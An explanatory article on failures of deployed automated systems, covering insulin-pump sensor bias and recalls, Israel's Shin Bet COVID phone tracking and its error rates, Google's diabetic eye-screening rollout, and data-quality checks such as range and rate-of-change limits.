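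Automated insulin systems need advance notice of meals because food usually raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it. Di Molfetta and colleagues recommend giving the usual kinds of rapid-acting insulin 10 to 20 minutes before eating. A system that waited for the sensor to show a rise would respond late, and the insulin would then need more time to take effect.

Users can also enter the wrong amount of carbohydrate. Suppose someone needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, enters 60 grams for lunch and eats only 30. The three extra units could lower glucose by 150 mg/dL. If the pump's background rate is 0.8 units an hour, it would have to stop for almost four hours to withhold three units, so the person would probably need to eat something.

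Isaacs (2026) reported in *Diabetes Dialogue*, in an article on a new framework for fully closed loops, that automated insulin delivery systems still relied on meal and exercise announcements in October 2026. Bellini (2026), in the same series, describes a first trial of MiniMed's Vivera algorithm in 24 adults. The results suggest the algorithm may keep glucose on target without meal announcements, but each phase of the trial lasted only three weeks. Removing the announcements would eliminate one source of error but make the system more dependent on its sensor.

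### A sensor that always reads too high

Feedback cannot correct a constant sensor error in the way it corrects a wrong dose. Suppose true glucose is 120 mg/dL, exactly on target, but the sensor reads 80 too high and shows 200. One unit still lowers glucose by 50, so the system gives

$$\frac{200 - 120}{50} = 1.6 \text{ units}$$

True glucose falls by 80, to 40, which is dangerously low. The sensor now reads 120, and the software treats the correction as a complete success.

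The software predicted that 1.6 units of insulin would lower the reading from 200 to 120, and they did, so more insulin data would not expose the error.

In this simplified model, the loop brings the reading to the target, so true glucose settles at

$$\text{true glucose} = \text{target} - \text{bias}$$

The table applies this to four sensors. All of them end up displaying 120.

| Sensor bias (mg/dL) | True glucose when the reading is 120 |
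|---|---|
| +80 | 40 |
| +15 | 105 |
| −35 | 155 |
| −80 | 200 |

A bias of 15 mg/dL does little harm here. Blauw and colleagues similarly consider typical errors of around 12% acceptable in a closed loop, but they regard errors of 40% or more as a safety problem. An 80 mg/dL error at a true glucose level of 120 mg/dL is an error of 67%.

The result also depends on whether the bias is proportional or constant. If the sensor read two-thirds too high at every level, it would still show 200 at a true level of 120, but 67 at a true level of 40. A low-glucose alarm set at 70 would then sound, though too late to prevent the low. With a constant error of 80, the alarm would never sound, because true glucose would have to fall to −10 for the reading to reach 70.

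### Dose limits, suspension and independent checks

Real systems have several protections that the simplified example leaves out. Many start from a preset background rate and increase it cautiously. Blauw and colleagues also recommend limiting the total insulin delivered in a given period, and using separate software that can reduce or block a dose it classes as unsafe.

Suppose the limit is 0.8 extra units every two hours. The biased sensor still shows 200, but the system can give only half the dose it calculates. True glucose falls to 80 instead of 40, and the sensor shows 160. If nobody discovers the error, the next 0.8 units lower true glucose to 40. The limit delays this fall by two hours, during which someone might notice the problem.

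A suspension rule stops insulin when glucose is low or the software predicts that it soon will be. The rule protects people well against an excessive meal dose or unexpected exercise if the sensor is roughly accurate. It does nothing in the example because it uses the same biased readings as the dose calculation.

Stopping the pump cannot remove insulin already in the body. Some experimental systems have a second pump for glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The software can then reverse a fall in glucose, but only if the sensor detects it. Blauw and colleagues cite a trial in which sensors read too high, which delayed the glucagon and made it less effective.

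An independent measurement, such as a finger-prick test, can expose the bias by showing 40 when the sensor shows 120. But Blauw and colleagues warn that users may test only every 12 hours, or even every 48. If a fault begins at a random time and the user tests every 12 hours, the next test will come six hours later on average. Users of factory-calibrated sensors may test even less often.

The finger-prick test can be wrong too, for example if the user has sugar on their fingers. Blauw and colleagues recommend that users repeat the test if it disagrees with the sensor, and recalibrate only if the disagreement is real. Otherwise, recalibrating an accurate sensor could introduce a lasting bias.

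Software may also catch a bias as it begins, if it begins suddenly. A jump of 80 mg/dL between readings five minutes apart is a change of 16 mg/dL a minute, far faster than glucose normally moves. If the same error builds up over two days, no single change will look suspicious.

The user may feel shaky or confused at 40 mg/dL and eat some sugar despite the normal sensor reading. This last protection fails if the user is asleep or, as is common after years of diabetes, no longer notices the symptoms of low glucose.

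### Pressure on the sensor

At night, people often get false low readings from lying on their glucose sensor. The pump then reduces or stops insulin even though glucose is normal. It restarts when the reading recovers, but glucose later rises because of the missed insulin.

One brief stop in insulin delivery should have a fairly small effect. If the pump normally gives 0.8 units an hour, a 30-minute stop withholds 0.4 units, enough to raise glucose by about 20 mg/dL. Longer or repeated stops have a larger effect.

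The treatment for a false low can do more harm than the pump's response. Suppose a parent sees the reading and gives 10 grams of sugar. If one unit of insulin covers 10 grams, the sugar raises glucose by about 50 mg/dL, more than twice the effect of the missed insulin. Di Molfetta and colleagues advise users of one system, CamAPS FX, to record such sugar as a treatment for low glucose, so that the software does not give insulin to cover it. This advice is sensible for a real low, but after a false one it leaves the extra sugar without a matching dose.

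*Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* (Altnickel, 2026) describes a 10-year-old boy who used CamAPS FX with a FreeStyle Libre 3 sensor. Over 14 days, pressure on the sensor repeatedly produced low readings, the system cut his insulin, and his glucose often rose afterwards. His caregivers intervened on 12 of the 14 nights, usually for one to two hours at a time.

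The caregivers gave the patient 18 manual correction doses for high glucose during the two weeks. By the time they gave a correction, the pump had often resumed insulin delivery, and the two doses together could cause a real low several hours later. The caregivers therefore watched him for 90 to 120 minutes after a correction.

This is weak evidence of how often the cycle happens or how much harm it does. It covers one child over two selected weeks, with no comparable record from before he used the system. Altnickel reports 14 readings or episodes below 70 mg/dL and 12 above 250, but not how many of the lows were false or how many of the highs followed one. The report mentions no blood tests confirming that the supposed false lows were false. Meals or a faulty infusion set, the tube that carries insulin into the body, could have caused some of the highs. The abstract links all 18 corrections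 to the cycle, but the case description gives 18 as the total for the whole period.

Altnickel presents the cycle only as a hypothesis for larger studies to test. Each step is plausible, but a short interruption alone does not easily explain the peak of 419 mg/dL.

Repeated false lows could also lead doctors to choose the wrong settings. Di Molfetta and colleagues count frequent or long insulin suspensions as a sign of low glucose if they recur on most days over two weeks. For lows between meals, one of their suggestions is to raise the system's glucose target by 10 mg/dL. If pressure on the sensor had caused the suspensions, that change would raise the user's glucose all day without removing the cause.

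### The Abbott sensor recall

A falsely low glucose reading can cause harm even without an automated pump. In November 2025 Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they could read too low over an extended period. By 7 January 2026 the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*.

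The notice describes wrong treatment decisions by people. A user who saw a falsely low reading might eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay an insulin dose. Either mistake raises glucose that may already be too high. The next reading could still be falsely low and lead the user to repeat the mistake, so a person who acts on each reading is also part of a feedback loop.

An automated pump would probably err in the same direction by giving less insulin. The notice includes instructions for finding the serial number when a sensor is used with a connected insulin device, but it does not report how many of the injured people used such a device. The recall is therefore evidence that a biased sensor can be dangerous, but not that automation caused these injuries. Altnickel's patient wore the same model of sensor, but the case report does not state whether his came from an affected batch.

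In its notice, the FDA tells patients to use a blood glucose meter when sensor readings do not match their symptoms or expectations. The meter is independent of the sensor, but people may not think to use it. Moderately high glucose often causes few symptoms, and a false low after exercise may match what the user expects. Abbott designed the sensors to replace finger-prick tests for most treatment decisions, so users had little reason to check every reading.

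### When stopping insulin is the hazard

A fault in Tandem's Mobi insulin pump could make it wrongly detect a blockage in the flow of insulin, sound an alarm and suspend delivery. Delivery stayed off until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted treatment, according to Newsroom America's account of the FDA notice. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem.

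The FDA published the notice on 25 November and put the recall in its most serious category (Ticong, 2026, *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall*). Tandem asked customers to stop using certain pumps and issued new instructions for the rest. Neither notice gives an injury rate per user, so the Mobi's higher injury count does not mean it was more dangerous than Abbott's sensors.

Stopping insulin delivery is an attractive default because an overdose can cause harm quickly. With a suspected blockage, whether stopping is safer depends on whether the blockage is real.

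| | Insulin is blocked | Insulin is flowing |
|---|---|---|
| **Pump sounds an alarm and stops** | The user loses little, because insulin was not getting through | The user gets no insulin until they respond |
| **Pump sounds an alarm and keeps trying** | Insulin may build up and arrive all at once if the blockage clears | The user keeps getting insulin |

Stopping an insulin pump when there is a blockage prevents a sudden surge of insulin, but stopping it after a false alarm causes the interruption in delivery that the alarm was meant to prevent. If real blockages are rare, most of the alarms may be false.

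The length of the stop also matters. With the figures used above, a 30-minute stop raises glucose by about 20 mg/dL. If the user sleeps through the alarm for six hours, the pump withholds 4.8 units, enough to raise glucose by about 240 mg/dL. These are rough estimates. Ketoacidosis also becomes a risk over six hours, because pump users normally have no long-acting insulin in their bodies.

Stopping a pump until a person restarts it is therefore safe only if someone is likely to respond. Many people will be asleep, and frequent alarms make a response less likely. *The results of ProHCL* (Griffin, Hagan and colleagues, 2026) found that 54.4% of users in an English pilot of hybrid closed-loop systems reported a greater burden from alarms. Where the danger of a surge is small, the pump could test the line again after a few minutes and restart by itself.

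An earlier Mobi recall involved a similar problem. According to the FDA notice, the software could wrongly detect a motor failure, apparently in the motor that makes the pump vibrate for alerts. That motor does not deliver insulin, but MedTech Dive reported that the resulting malfunction stopped delivery. Tandem had linked four serious injuries to the problem. The pump also had audible alarms, which weakens the argument for stopping delivery when it cannot vibrate to warn its user.

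Another recall led to a less drastic response. Tandem's Control-IQ+ software could misjudge the glucose trend after a gap in sensor data and give too much or too little insulin. According to the FDA's recall record, which covers 85 units, users were told to turn off the automatic adjustment and keep using the pump at their preset rates, which removed the faulty calculation without cutting off insulin.

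Blauw and colleagues recommend falling back to a preset insulin rate when sensor readings are missing for more than about 10 to 20 minutes. That rate is not always safe. If glucose was 60 mg/dL and falling when the signal disappeared, it would probably be better to suspend insulin briefly, whereas the preset rate would probably be better if glucose was steady at 180 mg/dL. A designer has to choose a response for each fault and decide how long it can continue without human intervention.

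### Benefits of automated delivery

Trials show that automated delivery improves glucose control despite these faults. Their main measure is usually time in range, the share of the day when glucose is within recommended limits, typically 70 to 180 mg/dL.

A 2026 review, *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, describes a trial in which 38 children aged 2 to 14 used a hybrid closed loop for eight weeks. They also tried an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor, and a system that could only reduce or stop insulin when it predicted low glucose. With the closed loop, glucose was in the target range for an average of 73% of the time in preschool children and 69% in school-aged children.

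| Gain in time in range with the closed loop | Preschool children | School-aged children |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with an ordinary pump and sensor | 8 percentage points | 15 percentage points |
| Compared with a system that only suspends insulin | 6 percentage points | 14 percentage points |

A gain of 15 percentage points is about 3.6 hours a day. The second row separates the benefit of full automation from that of automatic suspension. A system that can only suspend insulin cannot cause an overdose by adding insulin in response to a false high reading, but it also loses most of the improvement.

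Researchers usually calculate time in range from glucose sensor readings, so sensor errors can distort it. In the example with a bias of 80, the sensor would show perfect control while true glucose was 40. A blood test called HbA1c provides an independent check because it reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. In the trial of 38 children, overall HbA1c fell from 7.4% to 6.9%, which suggests that average glucose did improve.

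HbA1c cannot show whether an improvement came with more episodes of low glucose. During the hospital phase of a smaller trial in the same review, 21 children aged 6 to 12 spent 2.0% of their time below 70 mg/dL with a closed loop and 7.1% without it, a difference of more than an hour a day. Time below 70 mg/dL may also depend on sensor readings, so it is useful to count severe events that need treatment as well.

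Healio's *Hybrid closed-loop system lowers severe hypoglycemia, DKA rates in type 1 diabetes* (2023) reports on a year of everyday use of Tandem's Control-IQ system by people aged six and over. They had fewer cases of severe low glucose and ketoacidosis than expected from earlier data. The study had no concurrent control group, so better care in general or differences between the users could explain part of the improvement.

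The trials and the recalls are compatible because the trials measured average effects, while the recalls concern rare faults. Eight weeks of closed-loop use by 38 children adds up to less than six years of use, which is enough to measure a large change in average glucose but far too little to detect a fault that seriously injures one user in a thousand each year. Such a fault could still injure hundreds of people once several hundred thousand were using the device.

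Someone choosing a treatment also has to consider the errors people make when they manage their own insulin. They forget doses, miscount carbohydrates and sleep through low blood glucose, and the Abbott recall shows that a bad sensor can mislead them too. For most people with type 1 diabetes, the trial results favour automated delivery, provided they have a blood glucose meter and another way to take insulin if the pump stops.

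## Requirements that deployed systems do not meet

Trials of insulin systems measure how well the systems keep glucose in range, which is their purpose. Health authorities often put surveillance systems into use without such evidence, especially in an emergency, and then have to judge from everyday results whether the systems do what they are supposed to do.

### Specification and use

A functional requirement describes something a system must do, such as "identify people who were within 2 metres of a patient for at least 15 minutes". A tester could check this with something like the tram experiment. "Help stop the epidemic" is a goal rather than a requirement, because it is too vague to test.

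That requirement is still open to interpretation. It should set acceptable error rates, because no system finds every contact. For example, a system might have to find 80% of close contacts and flag no more than 1% of other people. The requirement should also specify the settings it covers, since a rule that works in a park may fail on a tram, and state how to count people for whom the system gives no answer. If a system is right about 95% of the people it assesses but cannot assess one in five, only 76% of people get a correct answer.

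To engineers, verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does its job in use. For an airport thermometer, verification might mean comparing its readings with a reference instrument, while validation would mean finding out how many infected passengers it detects. Medical researchers use "validation" more loosely, and often call any test on new patients' data a "validation study", even if nobody used the results to treat a patient.

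A system can fall short of its specification and still be useful. The exposure apps were poor at identifying people within 2 metres, but they probably prevented infections. A system can also meet its whole specification and still cause problems in a clinic if the specification omits something that matters there.

### Israel's phone tracking

On 15 March 2020 the Israeli government authorised the General Security Service (GSS), the domestic intelligence agency also known as Shin Bet, to help find the contacts of COVID-19 patients. The agency already had a secret database for security work, known as "the Tool". In Brookings' *How Israel's COVID-19 mass surveillance operation works*, Israel Democracy Institute researchers Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkowitz write that the Tool records the phone location, calls and texts (but not their content) and browsing history of everyone who uses Israeli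 telecom services.

The Health Ministry sent the GSS each patient's name, identity number and phone number. The GSS traced the patient's movements over the previous two weeks and looked for other phones nearby, to find people who had been less than 2 metres from the patient for at least 15 minutes. The ministry then sent those people a text message ordering them into quarantine for 14 days. The message did not give the place or exact time of the contact (Toch 2020, *Eroding Trust*), so recipients had little to check it against.

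The government chose the Tool because it had the usual shortage of contact tracers and because an app would have missed the roughly half a million ultra-Orthodox Israelis without smartphones.

Israel's State Comptroller, who audits the government, examined the programme in the summer of 2020. The main finding of the resulting report, *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*, was that the GSS's tools did not allow it to fully carry out its tasks. A parliamentary committee kept parts of the report secret on security grounds, and the published summary does not give the size of the Tool's location errors.

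A rough calculation shows how demanding 2 metres is. The Tool combined GPS positions with estimates from mobile-phone antennas. Suppose the estimated position of each phone has a random error with a standard deviation σ in both the north–south and the east–west direction. The probability that two phones lying side by side appear to be within r metres of each other is

$$P = 1 - e^{-r^2/(4\sigma^2)}$$

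If σ is 10 metres, the software would place only 1% of these pairs within 2 metres. An operator could catch 63% of them by widening the limit to 20 metres, but that would also flag 45% of pairs who were really 15 metres apart, perhaps in different buildings. Repeated readings over 15 minutes would help only if their errors were largely independent. A position on a map also doesn't show which floor someone is on.

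An Associated Press story in Arab News reported complaints from Israelis that the Tool had trouble indoors, where one infected resident might send a whole apartment building into quarantine.

By 3 August 2020 the ministry had sent the GSS the details of 62,219 patients, and the GSS had examined the contacts of 43,250 of them (70%). The Comptroller recommended that test centres record the phone number each person had used over the previous 14 days, which suggests that wrong or outdated numbers were part of the reason the GSS had not examined the other patients' contacts. If a patient gave a relative's number, the GSS would trace the relative's movements instead.

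### What the infection rates show

The GSS measured its effectiveness by the share of located contacts who later tested positive. By 3 August it had located 499,577 contacts, of whom 17,719 (3.5%) tested positive. Among contacts found by interviewing patients, the share was about 24%. The Tool therefore flagged about 28 people for each infection it found, compared with about four for interviewers.

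In September, the GSS replied to the draft audit that its rate had risen to 4.6%. The Health Ministry put the rate at 7.3% for the period from July, after adjusting for family members and duplicate contacts.

Toch treats the gap between the Tool and the interviews as a measure of error and concludes that the Tool needlessly quarantined three to eight times as many people as interviews did. The figures show that the Tool was an inefficient way to find infections, but they do not directly show how many of the people it flagged had been near a patient, because most close contacts never become infected. If a patient infects 10% of close contacts, 90% of the people flagged by a perfect tool would test negative.

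The relationship can be written as

$$\text{positive rate} = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

where q is the share of flagged people who really were close contacts, a is the infection rate among close contacts, and b is the infection rate among everyone else. A reasonable guess for b is 0.7%, because the 62,219 patients made up about that share of Israel's nine million people. The table shows the value of q for three possible values of a.

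| Infection rate among close contacts | True contacts if 3.5% test positive | True contacts if 7.3% test positive |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 53% | Not possible |
| 10% | 30% | 71% |
| 24% | 12% | 28% |

A positive rate of 3.5% is therefore consistent with the Tool being right about half the time or about one time in eight. If the Tool mostly flagged people in neighbourhoods with outbreaks, b would be higher and q lower.

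The bottom row uses the interviewers' 24% as the infection rate for all close contacts, which is probably too high. Patients can easily name the people they live with, who spend many hours with them and are often infected. If half of the contacts named in interviews live with the patient, and 40% of those are infected compared with 8% of the other half, the interviews would have a positive rate of 24%. A perfect tool that found only the contacts outside the home would have a rate of 8%. In the Leuven study, 9.8% of the contacts found by human tracers had the virus.

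The ministry's own adjustment is harder to interpret because removing duplicates raises the positive rate if the duplicates are mostly uninfected people, but removing family members should normally lower it. The rise to 7.3% may also reflect real improvement in the second period.

Testing also affects the comparison, because a contact who feels well may never take a test. If interviewers persuaded more people to get tested than text messages did, the figures would exaggerate the interviewers' advantage.

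The gap was much smaller in the ministry's later totals. From July 2020 to about the end of the year, the ministry counted 950,000 people quarantined because of the Tool, of whom 46,000 (4.8%) were infected, and about 900,000 quarantined through ordinary tracing, of whom 63,000 (7.0%) were infected.

Almost all of this change came from the interviews, whose rate fell from 24% to 7%, while the Tool's rate barely moved from 4.6%. The Israeli army took over contact tracing in August, and a larger staff may have reached more casual contacts, who are less likely to be infected. The totals may also be wrong. Shwartz Altshuler believes, based on her own analysis of official data, that the Tool found far fewer infected people than tracers did. By January 2021, judges who had accepted the ministry's statistics were questioning the assumptions behind them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court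 leans toward giving Shin Bet corona surveillance extension*.

#### The infections it found

The Tool did flag many infected people. The 17,719 contacts who tested positive equal 28% of the patients whose details the ministry had sent to the GSS. A random selection of 499,577 people would have included about 3,500 patients, so the Tool did roughly five times better than chance. Some of that advantage would come from flagging people in the same neighbourhoods as patients.

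The 28% may include people whom interviewers also reached, so it does not measure how many infections only the Tool could have found. The GSS estimated that the Tool located 40–60% of patients who were not relatives of another patient, the group for which help was most needed. All Israel News' *Abuse of power?* reports that the share of patients the Tool found fell from 20–30% in July 2020 to 9% in January 2021.

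A tool like this can provide useful leads even if it cannot meet a 2-metre requirement. A tracer who telephones someone on the list can ask whether they were on the patient's bus or in the flat upstairs. The Comptroller similarly recommended using the GSS's locations in interviews with patients. Ordering people into quarantine by text message depends much more on meeting the requirement, because it treats each location match as an established close contact.

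### How many people did Israel quarantine wrongly?

Nobody knows how many people the Tool sent into quarantine by mistake. Published estimates range from 12,000 to 400,000, partly because they cover different periods.

The lowest estimate comes from the Health Ministry. In the first week after the programme resumed in July 2020, the ministry sent quarantine messages to 70,949 people. About a third appealed, and it released nearly 12,000 of them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet's tracking system*. That is 17% of recipients, which is probably an underestimate because it counts everyone who did not appeal as correctly identified.

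Shwartz Altshuler estimated that the Tool had wrongly quarantined at least 100,000 people by about the end of 2020. At a court hearing in January 2021, Justice Isaac Amit put the number at almost 400,000. He added that if each of them took three days to get released, the economy had lost 1.2 million workdays.

Israel National News reported from a Supreme Court hearing that the Tool had sent 757,000 people into isolation and that about a third of the orders had led to an appeal. If the ministry granted 54% of those appeals, as it did in the first week, it released about 136,000 people. This rough calculation supports the estimate of at least 100,000.

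Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021), citing the court's later judgment, reports that about 40% of the messages proved unjustified on examination. Applied to all 950,000 people in the ministry's total, this rate gives 380,000, which is closer to Amit's number. But if officials examined only the messages that people had challenged, the rate among the rest was probably lower, because people who knew they had been near a patient had less reason to appeal. A total well above 100,000 therefore seems likely, while 400,000 is possible but has weaker support.

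These estimates count only people who were not close contacts, because quarantining a close contact was justified when the ministry ordered it, even if the person turned out to be uninfected. Treating the quarantine of everyone who tested negative as a mistake would give about 904,000 wrongful quarantines.

The programme also failed to quarantine people it should have. In February 2021 a technical fault left around 65,000 unvaccinated people without a quarantine order, according to The Times of Israel's *High Court limits Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance to those who won't cooperate*. A more accurate Tool would not have prevented this, because the fault was in sending the orders.

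### The 2021 court ruling

Four civil rights groups asked Israel's Supreme Court to strike down the law behind the programme. On 1 March 2021 the court voted six to one to leave the law standing but restrict its use. From 14 March the government could use the Tool only for patients who refused to cooperate with contact tracers or did not give details of their contacts. *The legality of using surveillance technology*, from Israel's mission in Geneva, explains that the judges accepted the law as an exceptional measure with safeguards but wanted to limit the harm to privacy.

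The court objected mainly to how the government had used its powers. Chief Justice Esther Hayut wrote that it had kept renewing the programme without clear criteria and without considering how much had changed since the start of the pandemic. By then Israel had more contact tracers and a vaccination campaign, and the government could have offered a civilian app. Several judges added that the Tool was inaccurate, for example with people on different floors of the same building. NPR's *Israel's Supreme Court Ends Spy Agency Cellphone Tracking Of COVID-19 Infections* (2021) reports that the court also considered human tracers more effective.

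Accuracy mattered because the court had to weigh the programme's benefits against its intrusion on privacy, and a less accurate tool has smaller benefits. The court therefore did not find that a system must meet its functional requirement to be lawful.

The deputy health minister, Yoav Kisch, called the ruling a crime against Israelis' health and said the tracking had saved more than 500,000 lives. He did not explain the figure, and it is not credible. By then Israel had recorded 5,758 deaths among 778,172 cases, a death rate of 0.74%. At that rate, infecting all nine million Israelis would have caused about 67,000 deaths.

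### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was accurate at the task its developers had set, but that task left out much of what happens in a clinic.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who might take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

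*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google's researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were trying the system. They found that the software required better images than the clinics could always provide. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

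The rule was sensible because a blurred or dark photograph may hide signs of disease, and a patient wrongly given the "all clear" could lose their sight. Rejecting a photograph had no drawbacks in the laboratory. At the clinics, it meant the nurse had to tell the patient to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, and some patients had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no disease in a rejected photograph, and they sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit it.

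An earlier test with Thai photographs could not have revealed this problem. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that the software, the Thai graders or both judged 4,595 of 29,943 images ungradable. The researchers measured accuracy only on the remaining 85%, where the software caught 96.8% of cases of moderate or worse disease and the human graders caught 73.4%.

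Suppose that 1,000 people with the disease come for screening, the software rejects 21% of their photographs, and it catches 97% of cases in the rest. It finds 766 people that day. The 210 people whose photographs were rejected get a diagnosis only if they go to the specialist. Screening finds about 98% of cases if all of them go and 87% if only half go, but the software's measured accuracy is 97% in both cases.

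Slow internet connections were another problem. The software ran on remote servers, and each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

Some of these problems had fairly simple remedies. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's records, instead of the system automatically referring everyone whose image it rejected. This spared some people an unnecessary journey without making the software less cautious.

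#### What later deployments changed

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger Thai trial that measured accuracy in daily use. Nine clinics used the system on 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. It caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked every image as a precaution. Both had a false positive rate of about 4.5%. The system therefore kept most of its accuracy in the clinics, so the main difficulty was fitting it into their work.

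The system has since screened more than 600,000 people in India. Staff there take up to three photographs of each eye and, if none is good enough, use drops to widen the pupils and try again. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites. On photographs of adequate quality, the software caught 97.0% of severe cases, with a false positive rate of 3.6%. The team, which included Google employees, recommends that all makers of medical AI publish such checks.

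The rejection rate had hardly changed. The software rejected 947 photographs, or 20.9% of the sample, while specialists considered only 13.1% ungradable. It therefore rejected at least 351 photographs that a specialist could have graded. It detected moderate or worse retinopathy in fewer photographs, 674. Because the programme refers anyone with an ungradable eye, poor images probably sent more people to a specialist than retinopathy did.

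Brant and colleagues set the quality threshold high to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis, and note that each institution could choose its own. The best setting probably differs between a hospital with an eye specialist on site and a village clinic several hours from one. At the threshold they chose, the software rejected 32.5% of photographs of people over 60, compared with 14.9% for younger people, possibly because of cataracts and pupils that do not open fully.

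Other eye-screening systems also receive images they cannot grade. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of systems in use, found that 3% to 24% of images were ungradable in several studies. In another study, the software rejected 36% of images, while an ophthalmologist rejected only 16%.

### Causes the cases share

Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that debates about the harms of AI often assume that the systems work. They group failures into four categories: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and misleading communication.

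The debate about Israel's phone tracking supports their point. Officials and critics mostly argued about whether saving lives justified the loss of privacy. In March 2021, four months after the Comptroller's findings came out, The Times of Israel still reported that the GSS could determine which phones had been within 2 metres of a patient. The ministry's text messages also overstated what the GSS knew, and the Comptroller recommended reviewing their wording to reflect the location findings more precisely. Even a perfect tool would have raised serious privacy concerns, but people who misjudge a tool's benefit cannot tell whether it justifies the loss of privacy.

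Such misjudgements occur partly because developers and officials measure something other than what the system has to achieve. The GSS tracked how many contacts tested positive, which is weak evidence about distance. Google's early tests measured accuracy on usable photographs, but patients needed a correct result or a follow-up visit that they could make. The missing measurements were fairly easy to define. The GSS could have tried the Tool on volunteers whose positions it knew, and Google could have counted how many of all the people screened ended up with a correct diagnosis.

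Another cause is testing or developing a system under conditions unlike those of its use. The GSS built the Tool for security work. An investigator following a few suspects can check a location against other evidence, and a false lead wastes some staff time. In contact tracing, the GSS applied the same data to hundreds of thousands of people, and a false lead could confine someone to their home for two weeks.

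Reusing data in this way is common. Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 people who work with AI at nine organisations, mostly in the car industry and none in health care. Several described using data collected for another purpose, without defining what quality the new purpose required.

A large dataset can omit the cases that matter most. One team studying car crashes had records of 10,000, but the most violent crashes had destroyed the recording equipment. An interviewee said the missing 10% accounted for 95% of fatal accidents. Ungradable eye photographs pose a milder version of this problem, because older patients produce more of them and may also have more eye disease.

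Poor data can also result from how organisations value the work of collecting it. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "data cascades" for problems that start in neglected data work and grow into failures later in the pipeline. Their title, *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, quotes a common attitude. Data work includes writing down the right phone number at a test centre and photographing an eye in a dim room with a queue outside. A mistake in either task can undo the work of engineers later in the pipeline, who may never learn of it.

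Teams may never learn of a defect because nobody is responsible for the whole pipeline. Gopinath and colleagues found that teams could usually explain their own stage, but nobody owned the links between stages. A defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, make a similar argument about products built on language models, where each company can usually see and control only its own components. They want auditors to test each component and also examine how the components interact.

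In Israel, test centres recorded the phone numbers, the GSS located the contacts, and the Health Ministry sent the orders and heard the appeals. Each successful appeal was evidence of a possible fault in the Tool, but the ministry could not repair the Tool. The Comptroller told the GSS to use the appeals that the ministry forwarded to check whether its location methods were at fault.

These explanations rely on hindsight, since researchers and auditors write about systems that went wrong. Two cases and 16 interviews cannot show how often the same conditions exist in systems that work well. The Israeli case also has possible explanations other than neglect. The GSS's leaders were reluctant to take part, and the government may have knowingly accepted a rough tool in March 2020 because it had few tracers and no vaccine.

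An emergency can justify using a system before anyone has shown that it works, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the system untested in the months that follow. The July 2020 law let the government extend the GSS's authority for at most 21 days at a time, and each renewal was an opportunity to ask for better evidence. According to Verfassungsblog, the government renewed the authority more or less automatically.

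## Checking the data before a system acts

An agency can catch some errors before they do harm by building data-quality gates into its pipeline. These automatic checks block, flag or replace doubtful data before the software uses it. For example, Google's eye-screening software had a rule that rejected poor photographs. Every kind of gate misses some errors, and designers can usually predict which ones.

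### Range and rate-of-change limits

A range limit rejects values that cannot be right, such as a negative glucose level or a county with more new infections in a day than residents. Impossible values turn up in public health data. *Computationally Assisted Quality Control for Public Health Data Streams* (Joshi, Mazaitis and colleagues, 2023) explains that some sources publish only a running total of cases. If a state corrects its total from 10,000 to 9,900, software that subtracts yesterday's total from today's will calculate −100 new cases. Impossible values are easy to recognise and very rarely need a person's attention.

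A range limit misses any wrong value that is plausible. If a biased glucose sensor shows 105 when the true level is 140, for example, the reading would pass any sensible limit. Narrowing the range is risky because extreme readings are often the ones that matter. Discarding every glucose reading below 50 would remove some faulty readings, but it would also hide the worst emergencies.

A rate-of-change limit compares each reading with the one before it. It catches sudden jumps but misses slow drift, and it can keep rejecting correct readings after an error. Suppose a system rejects any change in glucose of more than 25 mg/dL and keeps the last accepted value instead. When a sleeper rolls off the sensor, the reading returns from a false 70 to the true 120. The system rejects 120 because it is 50 above the last accepted value, then rejects the next reading for the same reason. It could go on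 using 70 all night. Allowing a larger change as more time passes since the last accepted reading would prevent this.

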